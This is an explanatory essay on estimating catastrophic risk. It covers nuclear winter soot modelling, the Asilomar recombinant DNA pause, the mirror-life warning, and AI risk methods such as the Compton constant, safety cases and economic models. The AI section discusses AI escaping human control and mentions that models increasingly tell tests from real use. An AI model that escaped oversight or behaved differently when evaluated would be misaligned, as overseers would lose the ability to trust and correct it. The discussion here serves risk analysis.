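| Fire | Assumed to be a firestorm | Simulated, with no firestorm |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes, after losses to rain | 3.7 million tonnes, before most losses |
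| Share that rises above the weather | 60 to 70 per cent within weeks | About 6 per cent |
| Result | More than a decade of severe cooling | Slight cooling for up to five years |

The two studies disagree mainly about what share of the soot rises above the weather. Mills and colleagues had about 15 times as much soot there as Reisner and colleagues did. The difference in total soot accounts for a factor of only 1.4, and the difference in the share that rises accounts for the remaining factor of about 11. The climate models are hardly in dispute. When the Los Alamos team placed 5 million tonnes of soot at the height used in earlier work, they found much the same cooling.

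### The argument over fuel and firestorms

Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that Reisner and colleagues had not simulated the worst case. A firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and they calculated that the area directly under the simulated bomb had only 1.4. They also objected that the simulated air was too dry and stable for clouds to form above the fire. Water vapour condensing in such clouds releases heat, which can push smoke higher. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires in Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

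Los Alamos had chosen Atlanta partly because it had good data on buildings there and partly because, as a weapons laboratory, it was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. These reasons don't make an American suburb a good substitute for Karachi or Mumbai.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019), the Los Alamos team reran its fire simulation with more fuel. The fire made about twice as much soot with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and about six times as much with 720, because an intense fire runs short of oxygen. The team argued that Indian and Pakistani cities consist largely of concrete, which would collapse into rubble and smother the flames. They had also counted all the carbon in the burned fuel as soot, which they estimated overstated the amount 10 to 100 times. They agreed that the heat released by clouds needed more work, but pointed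 out that the same clouds produce rain.

The reply only partly closes the gap. Six times the original soot, with the same 6 per cent rising above the weather, would put about 1.3 million tonnes there, well below the 5 million in the standard scenario but too much to dismiss. The share that rises might be larger in a hotter fire or in moist air. But if the team did overstate the soot by a factor of 10, even the densest city would contribute very little.

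Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, found results between the two. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) simulated individual smoke plumes and fed them into a climate model. ZME Science reports that the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C if dense cities burned and hardly at all if only suburbs did. The smoke affected the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

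The most important unknowns are therefore how much fuel modern cities contain and whether it would burn as a firestorm. Researchers could learn much about both without a nuclear war by surveying buildings and burning samples of their materials. In 2019, Jon Reisner of Los Alamos asked other scientists to help with this kind of work.

### How many people might starve

Famine estimates must also account for effects on crops and people. Mills and colleagues found that frosts would shorten the growing season by up to 40 days in the main farming regions for several years. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) mentions a 2007 estimate that a billion people could starve.

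Lili Xia, Robock and others made a more detailed estimate in *Nature Food* in 2022, using models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that 5 million tonnes of soot would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. A larger war between India and Pakistan could starve more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. These figures assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible after a nuclear war but far from certain. Rationing or new crops could also save many lives.

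The first figure is about a quarter of the 2007 estimate for a war of the same size, so assumptions about food matter a lot even for the same amount of soot. The larger totals for India and Pakistan reflect bigger arsenals. Hess cites a 2019 projection in which the two countries use 250 weapons, kill 40 to 125 million people directly and release 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot.

Hess concludes that until scientists resolve these problems there is an obligation to assume the worst case. Multiplying the death toll by its probability gives a less absolute reason to take famine seriously. If the war occurs, and the 5 million tonnes of soot would cause 255 million deaths from hunger by reaching the stratosphere, then even a one-in-ten chance of it getting there means about 25 million expected deaths. That is enough to justify food reserves, which would also help after a large volcanic eruption.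 It is a weaker guide to how many weapons a country should keep, because that depends on how changing the number would affect the chance of war.

### The National Academies study of 2025

Congress asked for an independent review in the law that set the US defence programme for 2021. The review committee published its report on 25 June 2025. It described four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile because it would want to keep some weapons in reserve. Many earlier studies were based on scenarios with tens of thousands of warheads, far more than countries now have.

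The committee reviewed what scientists know about each link and found gaps in every case. It did no modelling of its own and did not predict the outcome of any scenario.

| Link | Main uncertainties |
|---|---|
| Use of weapons | The number of explosions, the targets, the weather and the season |
| Fires | Fuel in modern cities, how rubble burns, and whether the blast spreads or puts out flames |
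| Smoke | The share that is soot, how high it rises and how quickly rain removes it |
| Climate | Clouds in very thick smoke, and the oceans, where the results rely on one model |
| Ecosystems | Responses to sudden cooling, since most research concerns gradual warming |
| Society | How people, markets and trade would react |

The National Academies committee considered climate simulations relatively robust, but simulations of the fires and human behaviour much less so. It noted the paradox that policymakers most need answers about the subjects scientists understand least.

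It mainly recommended a series of model comparisons, a method that climate scientists have used for decades. Several groups run different models with the same inputs, so any difference in the results must come from the models. Each comparison would then pass a low and a high value to the next link. Such comparisons would have helped in the Los Alamos dispute, where the two sides simulated different cities and different types of fire, using different methods.

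The committee declined to rank its many recommendations, which made it easier for agencies to do nothing. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (October 2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford University, stated that no federal agency had developed a research programme and that no measurements existed of the smoke from burning buildings.

### New modelling and the UN panel

Recent studies have looked mainly at ozone. Le Page reports that work presented in May 2026 by Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal found that a war between India and Pakistan could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even the smaller war would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia.

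The skin-cancer study starts with 5 million or 150 million tonnes of soot already in the atmosphere, so it adds to what scientists know about the effects of high-altitude soot, but not about whether the soot would get there.

The United Nations is carrying out a wider review. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up an independent scientific panel for its first study of the subject since 1988. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, counts 144 countries in favour. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China voted in favour, and the United States and the other nuclear-armed states abstained.

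The panel has 21 members. Its chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told delegates in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025) that the panel had formed three working groups, on physical effects, on people and ecosystems, and on economies and governments. It will identify where scientists agree and where more research is needed. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes a public consultation in New York that April, and the panel met in Geneva in September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) still described the panel's work as in progress. The final report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

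### Whether the theory changed policy

American officials were more sceptical in private than the public debate might suggest. A classified intelligence assessment from 1984 found the theory scientifically unconvincing. It predicted that the Soviet Union would exploit nuclear winter as propaganda while keeping its strategy and its missiles. It also said that if Soviet leaders did take the idea seriously, they would probably demand a very high standard of proof, because the theory would undermine their military doctrine.

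The Reagan administration publicly accepted that severe cooling was possible. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon argued that this possibility made deterrence and missile defence even more important. Officials thus saw support for their existing policy in the same finding that led Sagan to call for deep cuts in weapons.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, said in a 2000 interview that Russian and American scientists' work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Ross thinks Gorbachev took the danger much more seriously than the Reagan administration did. But Gorbachev was looking back after many years, and he had other strong reasons to want disarmament, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

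The treaties show little sign of Sagan's threshold. The 1991 START agreement allowed each superpower 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. Its successor, New START, which ran until February 2026, allowed 1,550 deployed warheads each, or 3,100 together, which is still above the top of Sagan's range. If the theory influenced arms control, it probably made leaders more willing to negotiate, since it evidently did not determine how far they cut.

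### Whether advocacy damaged the science

Critics have long complained that campaigning made the research untrustworthy. In 1986 the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the field had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity. The Kuwait forecast did lasting harm to the field's credibility. In *Nuclear winter scepticism*, an online discussion decades later, one participant cites it as the most prominent case of "crying wolf" and refuses to trust the models until they have been tested against real events.

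That demand for testing is reasonable whatever one thinks of Sagan. His mistake was to base public predictions on the least certain parts of the theory, the threshold and how high smoke would rise. When those predictions failed, many people also lost confidence in the better-supported claim that large amounts of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth.

Ross replies that the critics had interests too. Weapons laboratories benefit from spending on nuclear arms, and their scientists have accused university researchers of political motives without mentioning their own interest. He quotes a Los Alamos scientist who urged colleagues to be "very even handed", and objects that a preference for moderate estimates is itself a bias if the evidence points to severe ones. Ross also complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with university scientists, who learn about the laboratories' work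 only from talks and publications.

Scientists' affiliations explain less about their findings than Ross suggests. The Livermore scientists found substantial cooling when dense cities burned, and Reisner and colleagues published the run in which their model reproduced Robock's result. University scientists helped show that TTAPS had exaggerated the cold. As with the collider reviews, a possible motive for bias is a reason to check the work more closely, but it doesn't prove that the work is wrong.

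It is also hard to see how Sagan could have kept quiet, since the arsenals already existed and governments had not investigated the danger in the four decades since Hiroshima. But he could have published the same warning with a wide range of outcomes and without a threshold. Robock still campaigns openly, and *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, his page at Rutgers University, lists talks, films and a nuclear winter song beside the scientific papers. This campaigning gives opponents an easy reason to ignore the papers, even though it has no bearing on how high soot rises, and it makes a shared test with the weapons laboratories more valuable to both sides.

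## Research paused before the evidence was in: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Sagan warned about weapons that already existed. Biologists have sometimes been in a stronger position, because what they feared did not exist yet and only they could make it. In 1974 they suspended some recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. Fifty years later another group urged scientists not to create "mirror" organisms without strong evidence that it would be safe. In both cases the evidence of danger was thin, and the scientists chose to hold back before looking for better evidence.

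### The letter of 1974

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues combined DNA from a tumour virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria. According to AI Impacts, other scientists persuaded him to stop because they feared the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory.

The US National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg for advice. In April 1974 he met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, they asked biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, they wanted to stop work with animal tumour viruses and work that might make bacteria more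 toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other recombinant DNA research could continue.

Nobody had seen a recombinant organism harm anyone. The fear rested on analogy. Bacteria spread easily and tumour viruses cause cancer, so bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might spread cancer. Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

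### From a ban to graded rules

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. According to Time, 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters attended. AI Impacts suggests that the organisers may have invited journalists to avoid accusations of a cover-up so soon after Watergate. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting "contentious and grueling". Watson had helped to write the 1974 letter but now opposed any regulation. *Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post on Berg's recollections, says the others soundly overruled him.

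The scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with rules that were stricter for experiments estimated to be more dangerous. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice at the bench to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. For one class of experiments, the 1976 rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed no more than about one in 100 million bacteria to do so. The two kinds of containment fail for different reasons, so a disaster would usually require both to fail. The scientists still ruled out experiments with highly dangerous microbes or toxin genes.

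The scientists had very little new evidence about the danger when they ended the recombinant DNA moratorium after seven months. They ended it because they had worked out safety rules that would limit the harm if their fears were justified. The NIH then made the rules a condition of its grants, which gave them more force than the letter that had called for the moratorium.

### How the rules loosened

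Researchers gathered better evidence over the next few years. NIH scientists tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Biologists also learned that species exchange DNA in nature more often than they had thought, which gave them a rough equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument.

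Experience provided a third kind of evidence. By 1995 biologists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. Under the drug-trial rule of 3/*n*, even one million harmless experiments would put the average risk below about three in a million per experiment. This bound applies only to the kinds of experiments biologists did, with the precautions they took, and not to those they had ruled out.

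The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special containment. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but that without data, "it was sensible to choose the prudent approach". In 2015 he recalled that his committee's members had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk".

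Berg was defending his own decision, but his reasoning is sound. As with the LHC, a safe outcome does not settle whether the decision was right. The decision is better judged by what the biologists knew in 1974 and what they gave up by pausing. Seven months was a short delay for a chance to design safeguards. The years of strict rules that followed are harder to defend, because evidence against the feared dangers kept growing.

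### Complaints about Asilomar

Some biologists thought the precautions hindered research too much. Few laboratories met the highest containment standards, so in 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. Berg himself worried that the public uproar would prevent scientists from studying human genes.

Other critics thought the scientists had been too lenient with themselves. Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar that the guidelines were designed mostly by scientists. Many of them wanted to do the research they were regulating. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents examined them. The panel let the work proceed with a few extra safeguards. This suggests that people with no stake in the research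 could review it competently, and that the scientists' guidelines were not badly wrong.

The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could settle the safety rules in a few days. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes a television debate in which the MIT biologist Ethan Signer appeared with Berg and called recombinant DNA an "invitation for abuse" that could lead to the genetic engineering of people. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible. But containment rules protect against accidents and do little to prevent deliberate misuse, so Asilomar's most reassuring result did not address Signer's objection.

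### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and ordinary life could not evolve into one.

Scientists warned as early as 1992 that mirror organisms might be immune to attack from normal life, but researchers were still drawn to the idea of making them. Stephen Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. The foundation awarded two grants that year, totaling nearly $4 million. Also in 2019, the charitable funder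 Open Philanthropy began to support biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who investigated whether mirror life was dangerous.

In December 2024 Esvelt and 37 other scientists published their conclusions in *Science*. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) says that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. The group included two Nobel laureates, and some of its members had been among the leaders in trying to create mirror life (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Their change of mind carries some weight because they were arguing against their own research plans.

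They argue that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium, or not at all. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be similarly ineffective against it. If it could also grow outside the laboratory, it might spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild species.

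Adamala and colleagues did not think containment would solve the problem, since one escape might be irreversible and accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Someone could also deliberately remove any safeguards built into the organism.

The scientists who warned about mirror life gave no probability for the worst outcome, but wrote that they could not rule it out. The same is true of many imaginary disasters, so a ban needs more justification. They also described a specific mechanism and had some experimental support for it, since mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. And a ban would sacrifice very little, because researchers can already make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living mirror cell.

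A break-even calculation shows how much the low cost matters. Suppose that mirror bacteria would save 100,000 lives that no other method could save, and that the worst outcome would kill 4 billion people. Creating them would then cost more lives than it saved, on average, if the chance of that outcome exceeded

100,000 ÷ (4 × 10⁹) = 1 in 40,000.

The two inputs are only illustrative, but anyone who wants to go ahead would have to defend a probability of disaster below a figure like this one. The case for holding back does not require showing that disaster is likely.

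Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They said that research with that aim should be forbidden and that funders should refuse to support it. They also proposed restrictions on a few key precursors. They asked for no new limits on research into mirror molecules for other purposes, and they supported continuing most work on synthetic cells, which scientists assemble from non-living parts.

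### Objections to the warning

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Adamala and colleagues accept that the bacteria would have trouble using some nutrients, but think the lack of predators might make up for it. Nobody has measured either effect in a living mirror organism. Ellington's objection is a reason to think a global catastrophe less likely, but a weak competitor could still do serious damage in the places where it thrived.

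The immune argument is uncertain too. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), a review of the first year after the warning, points out that the sugars immune systems use to tell friend from foe vary in handedness between species. Some immune systems might therefore be better prepared for mirror molecules than the warning implies.

Ellington also doubted that scientists should raise the alarm so far in advance. Early warnings can damage a field's credibility, as Sagan's forecast about Kuwait did. The adviser Gérard Escher was concerned about public narratives that run ahead of the science, according to GESDA's report on a Geneva meeting, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). But a late warning would have to overcome companies and laboratories that had already invested in the work. Adamala and colleagues could ask for a ban in 2024, when hardly anyone's career depended on that work.

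A pause might also just move the research abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, warns that scientists might leave the United States if other countries did not adopt similar limits. This is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but a weaker reason to fund the work at home, since escaped mirror organisms would threaten every country, wherever they were made.

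### Where the question stood in 2026

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that by July 2026 no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. Several American funders had said they would not pay for such work. Britain's main public research funder had only listed mirror biology among the topics with potential for misuse. Scientists had also met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies to discuss the danger.

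At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (WHO, 2026), the World Health Organization found few foreseeable benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophe, but said only that it was following the science and taking part in discussions.

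None of this was a formal moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland in February that he was disappointed, because a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life seemed to him completely uncontroversial. In November, nearly two years after the warning, RAND, an American research institute, published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) to give officials a shared set of facts before they debated what to do.

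### Why a voluntary pause can hold

Four circumstances made restraint easier in both cases.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do the work | A small number of laboratories | Nobody yet |
| Near-term gains | Great scientific interest, but products years away | Few that mirror molecules cannot provide |
| Place to stop | Named types of experiment | Clear for whole organisms, disputed for precursors |
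| Safer tests of the fear | Weakened bacteria and animal studies | Studies of mirror molecules |

Because there were few laboratories, biologists knew who might break the moratorium, and most of those people depended on public grants and on one another's good opinion. Influenza researchers were in a similar position in 2012, after two groups studying bird flu found evidence that someone could create a more transmissible virus. Scientists in the field announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting about a year, and the US government then introduced new oversight rules.

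The cost of creating mirror life limits how many people could attempt it. James Smith, who directs a fund that organises discussions of the risk, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at roughly $500 million to $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites a higher estimate, that succeeding within a decade would take funding comparable to the $3.8 billion Human Genome Project. Either sum would be hard to raise in secret, but the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warn that further progress could lower the cost and let more people try.

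Commercial interest can also grow quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA methods in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech started in 1976. If Berg had made his appeal a few years later, he would have had to persuade investors as well as colleagues. John Glass, one of the scientists behind the mirror-life warning, told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life and keep it safely contained.

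Scientists agree much less about which work short of a whole mirror organism should be off limits. Some regard one important component as a red line, while others want it because it would make mirror molecules cheaper to produce. Fady says biosecurity specialists tend to favour wider limits, while people in medicine and biotechnology fear losing useful research. A line at the organism itself is easy to understand but leaves very little time to react if somebody approaches it. An earlier line provides more warning, but it hinders research more and gives more people a reason to cross it.

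The two cases differ most in timing. In 1974, biologists gave up experiments they could have done the next day, but they expected an answer within months. Mirror-life researchers have given up, perhaps for good, work they cannot yet do. Their restraint has therefore not been seriously tested, and may not be for another 10 to 30 years, the usual estimate of when mirror life might become possible. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many experts initially thought self-regulation might be enough, but that many of them judged the existing controls insufficient after working through future scenarios. One proposal is to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that prohibits germ warfare.

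### What evidence would lift the pause

Scientists could relax the rules on recombinant DNA gradually. They began with weakened bacteria, watched what happened, and then moved on to less restricted work. A mistake at an early stage would probably have been small and local. If the warning about mirror life is right, researchers could not safely learn this way, because the first escape might be catastrophic. There is also no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because as far as anyone knows, no mirror organism has ever lived on Earth.

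The evidence would have to come from testing each step in the argument, which does not require a mirror organism. Fady's centre has run computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. He wants the next experiments to test whether immune systems would really fail to detect the bacteria, which he thinks should not be hard to check. His centre has listed such questions and is supporting research to answer them.

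These experiments could strengthen the fear more easily than they could remove it. If mirror molecules repeatedly failed to provoke an immune response, the case for a ban would be much stronger. If they provoked a strong response in people and mice, the danger to human health would look smaller, but other animals and plants might still be vulnerable. A convincing case for safety would need to show that some barrier, such as immunity, predators or a shortage of nutrients, would stop mirror bacteria in nearly every environment, and that nobody could engineer a way around it.

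Adamala and colleagues did not define "compelling evidence" or say who would judge it. The 1974 letter at least led to a conference where scientists could end the moratorium. Without a similar procedure, supporters of mirror life could call the evidence compelling after a few favourable results, and opponents could reject any result.

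## Attempts to use these methods on AI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute tried something close to the biologists' method when it published an open letter calling for a pause in building powerful AI systems. More than 33,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but the leading companies kept building them. Two years later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and co-author of the 2005 paper on the observer selection effect, followed the Los Alamos model instead and asked AI companies to calculate the danger first. Economists, safety engineers and international panels have borrowed other methods from the earlier cases.

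### The Compton constant

Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies compute a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped a figure calculated by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

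Tegmark put his own figure at 90 per cent. The Guardian describes this as the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, but the constant measures the probability that people would lose control of it. These are different events, because people could lose control of a system that then did limited harm, and a system could pose a threat that never came about. Anyone who multiplies the 90 per cent by a number of deaths needs to know which event it refers to.

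The figure appears to rest on a model, in the paper with the students, of how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. That depends on the gap in ability, which nobody knows for systems that do not exist yet. In July 2026, Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the humans at a zoo are not the ones in the cages because the smarter species tends to dominate. This analogy is a fair reason to take the danger seriously, although people design and train AI systems, which zoo animals did not do with humans. We cannot use it to work out whether the probability is 90 per cent or 30.

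Compton is an odd person to invoke for such a calculation, since no known calculation could have produced his figure. The Guardian gives it as one in three million, but Buck wrote three in a million, which is nine times as high. Readers can tell which version is right by checking Buck's article, but not by redoing the physics.

In LA-602, the Los Alamos physicists could assume the worst about the reactions and still conclude that the fire would go out, because the size of a nucleus limited how fast the fire could gain energy. A limit like that is better than a probability, but AI researchers know of no quantity that sets one. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, and often cannot trace how a particular input leads to an output. The goal a developer uses in training also captures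 only part of what the developer wants.

An analyst who assumes the worst about a future system's aims, abilities and safeguards will therefore conclude that disaster is certain, and one who assumes the best will find no risk, so the result only reflects what each assumed. The physicists also knew roughly how hot their bomb would get, whereas AI developers are unsure what their next model will be able to do.

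Agreement among companies would not help much either. They use similar methods, share many assumptions and have the same commercial reasons to want a low number, so several matching figures might be little better evidence than one.

The more useful part of Buck's story is the idea of a limit on the risk. A government could set one for AI without any theory of how AI systems behave, and before a company had a finished product to defend. Kent asked for much the same thing for colliders. A company would have to explain why it thinks its system meets the limit, though the limit alone would not show whether it does.

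### How much confidence a safety case deserves

Engineers usually give that explanation in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer divides one large claim into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by a test or other evidence. For AI, the simplest kind is an inability argument, an argument that a model is not capable enough to do a certain kind of harm even if someone asks it to.

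Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to work out how much confidence to place in an inability argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They found it hard to express that confidence as a number, but found that trying to do so could improve the safety case, presumably because people who have to put a figure on every claim are likely to notice the weak ones. They propose a way for developers to decide which possible flaws in an argument to investigate first, and suggest how to explain the remaining doubt to the executives who make the decision.

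Barrett and colleagues used a Delphi method to estimate confidence in the smallest claims. In this method, experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. Language models played all the experts, which makes the exercise easy to repeat and leaves a full record of the reasoning. But models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, as Feynman and Kinoshita did when they shared a faulty equation.

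Even a rough figure for doubt can change the result enormously. Suppose a company claims that its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 5 per cent chance that the safety argument fails, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The total is

(10⁻⁶ × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴,

or 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the company's figure. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, expected deaths rise from 8,000 to 4 million.

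Now suppose that somebody estimates the risk at 10 per cent, with the same doubts about the argument:

(0.1 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0955,

or about 9.6 per cent. The total falls slightly because catastrophe is less likely here if the argument is wrong. If it were 50 per cent likely in that case, the total would still be only 12 per cent.

A small chance of error is therefore a much bigger problem for people who call the risk from AI negligible than for people who call it large. Sceptics need much more doubt to bring down the 10 per cent figure. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the argument for it is wrong, and who thinks catastrophe almost impossible in that case, would still put the risk at about 1 per cent, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

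If there is a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe when the argument fails, its chance of failing would have to be below one in 10,000 to bring the company's total down to around one in a million. Nobody can currently show that for an AI safety case. Bengio and colleagues point out that established safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, and that computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances about AI.

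The company could add a second argument, perhaps that it could contain the model even if the model were dangerous. If each argument has a 5 per cent chance of failing and the two are independent, the floor on the risk drops from one in 2,000 to one in 40,000. But both arguments may assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from use. If this assumption has a 2 per cent chance of being false, the floor cannot be lower than one in 5,000.

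The 1 per cent in these examples is invented, and the right figure depends on the claim. If the argument about cyberattacks failed, the likely result would be more successful hacking, which is bad but much less serious than extinction. For an argument that a very capable system will accept human control, 1 per cent might be far too low. Companies that publish safety cases could help by saying what they expect to happen if each main claim is wrong.

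### How much growth to give up

Economists have asked what a sensible society would do if it accepted that AI might cause extinction. Jones (2023), in *The AI Dilemma*, starts with a simple case in which AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year that people use it. Jones asks how long people should keep using AI if they can stop at any time and keep what they have gained.

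The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with what they consume. Let *V* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones sets *V* at about 6 today. As people get richer, *V* rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. Each further year of AI is worth the risk as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × *V*.

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, people should stop when *V* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which played the same part in Weitzman's theorem. If risk aversion is 1, *V* increases by one each time the logarithm of consumption does. It rises from 6 today to 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's level, which takes 40 years. If risk aversion is 2, *V* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and it reaches 10 after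 consumption has grown by only 57 per cent.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2.4% |

So a society with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth, and one with a risk aversion of 2 would stop within five years. Economists consider both values reasonable. The result is even more sensitive to the yearly risk from AI, which nobody can measure to within a factor of two. If that risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, people should stop when *V* reached 5. *V* is already 6, so they should never start, whatever their risk aversion.

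Jones found an important exception when AI also helps people live longer. Even very cautious people may then accept large risks, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, and who cares only about the average number of years, would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of death for the chance to live another 80 instead. The calculation counts only people who are already alive. It leaves out later generations, who would lose everything in an extinction without gaining from their ancestors' longer lives.

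### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how much to spend on protection if AI development continues. Jones begins with Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of its output through reduced economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

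American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth

0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

per person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of output every year, provided the money works. In Jones's fuller model, most of the scenarios justify at least 1 per cent a year, Jones finds, even if future generations count for nothing.

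Some individual results are much higher. According to the investment newsletter *preventing the terminator scenario*, the best level of spending is 8.3 per cent of output a year if the risk over ten years is half of Jones's main assumption. It is 5.9 per cent if the spending removes only 20 per cent of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 per cent if people also value the lives of their descendants.

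These models avoid the main problem with Weitzman's theorem because they treat extinction as a single outcome with a stated probability and a finite cost. The expected loss therefore stays finite, and the shape of the tail does not matter. But Weitzman's doubts about using the value of a statistical life in a global catastrophe still apply. Jones's figure of $10 million is probably too low, which strengthens the case for spending.

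The argument is weaker on how much safety the money would buy. During the pandemic, governments could count deaths and see roughly whether their measures were working. No one has measured how far a billion dollars of AI safety research lowers the chance of extinction. The effect may also differ greatly between threats. Jones considers, for example, the danger that someone uses a future chatbot to design a lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. Vaccines and disease monitoring would help against that, but would do little to keep a powerful AI system under human control.

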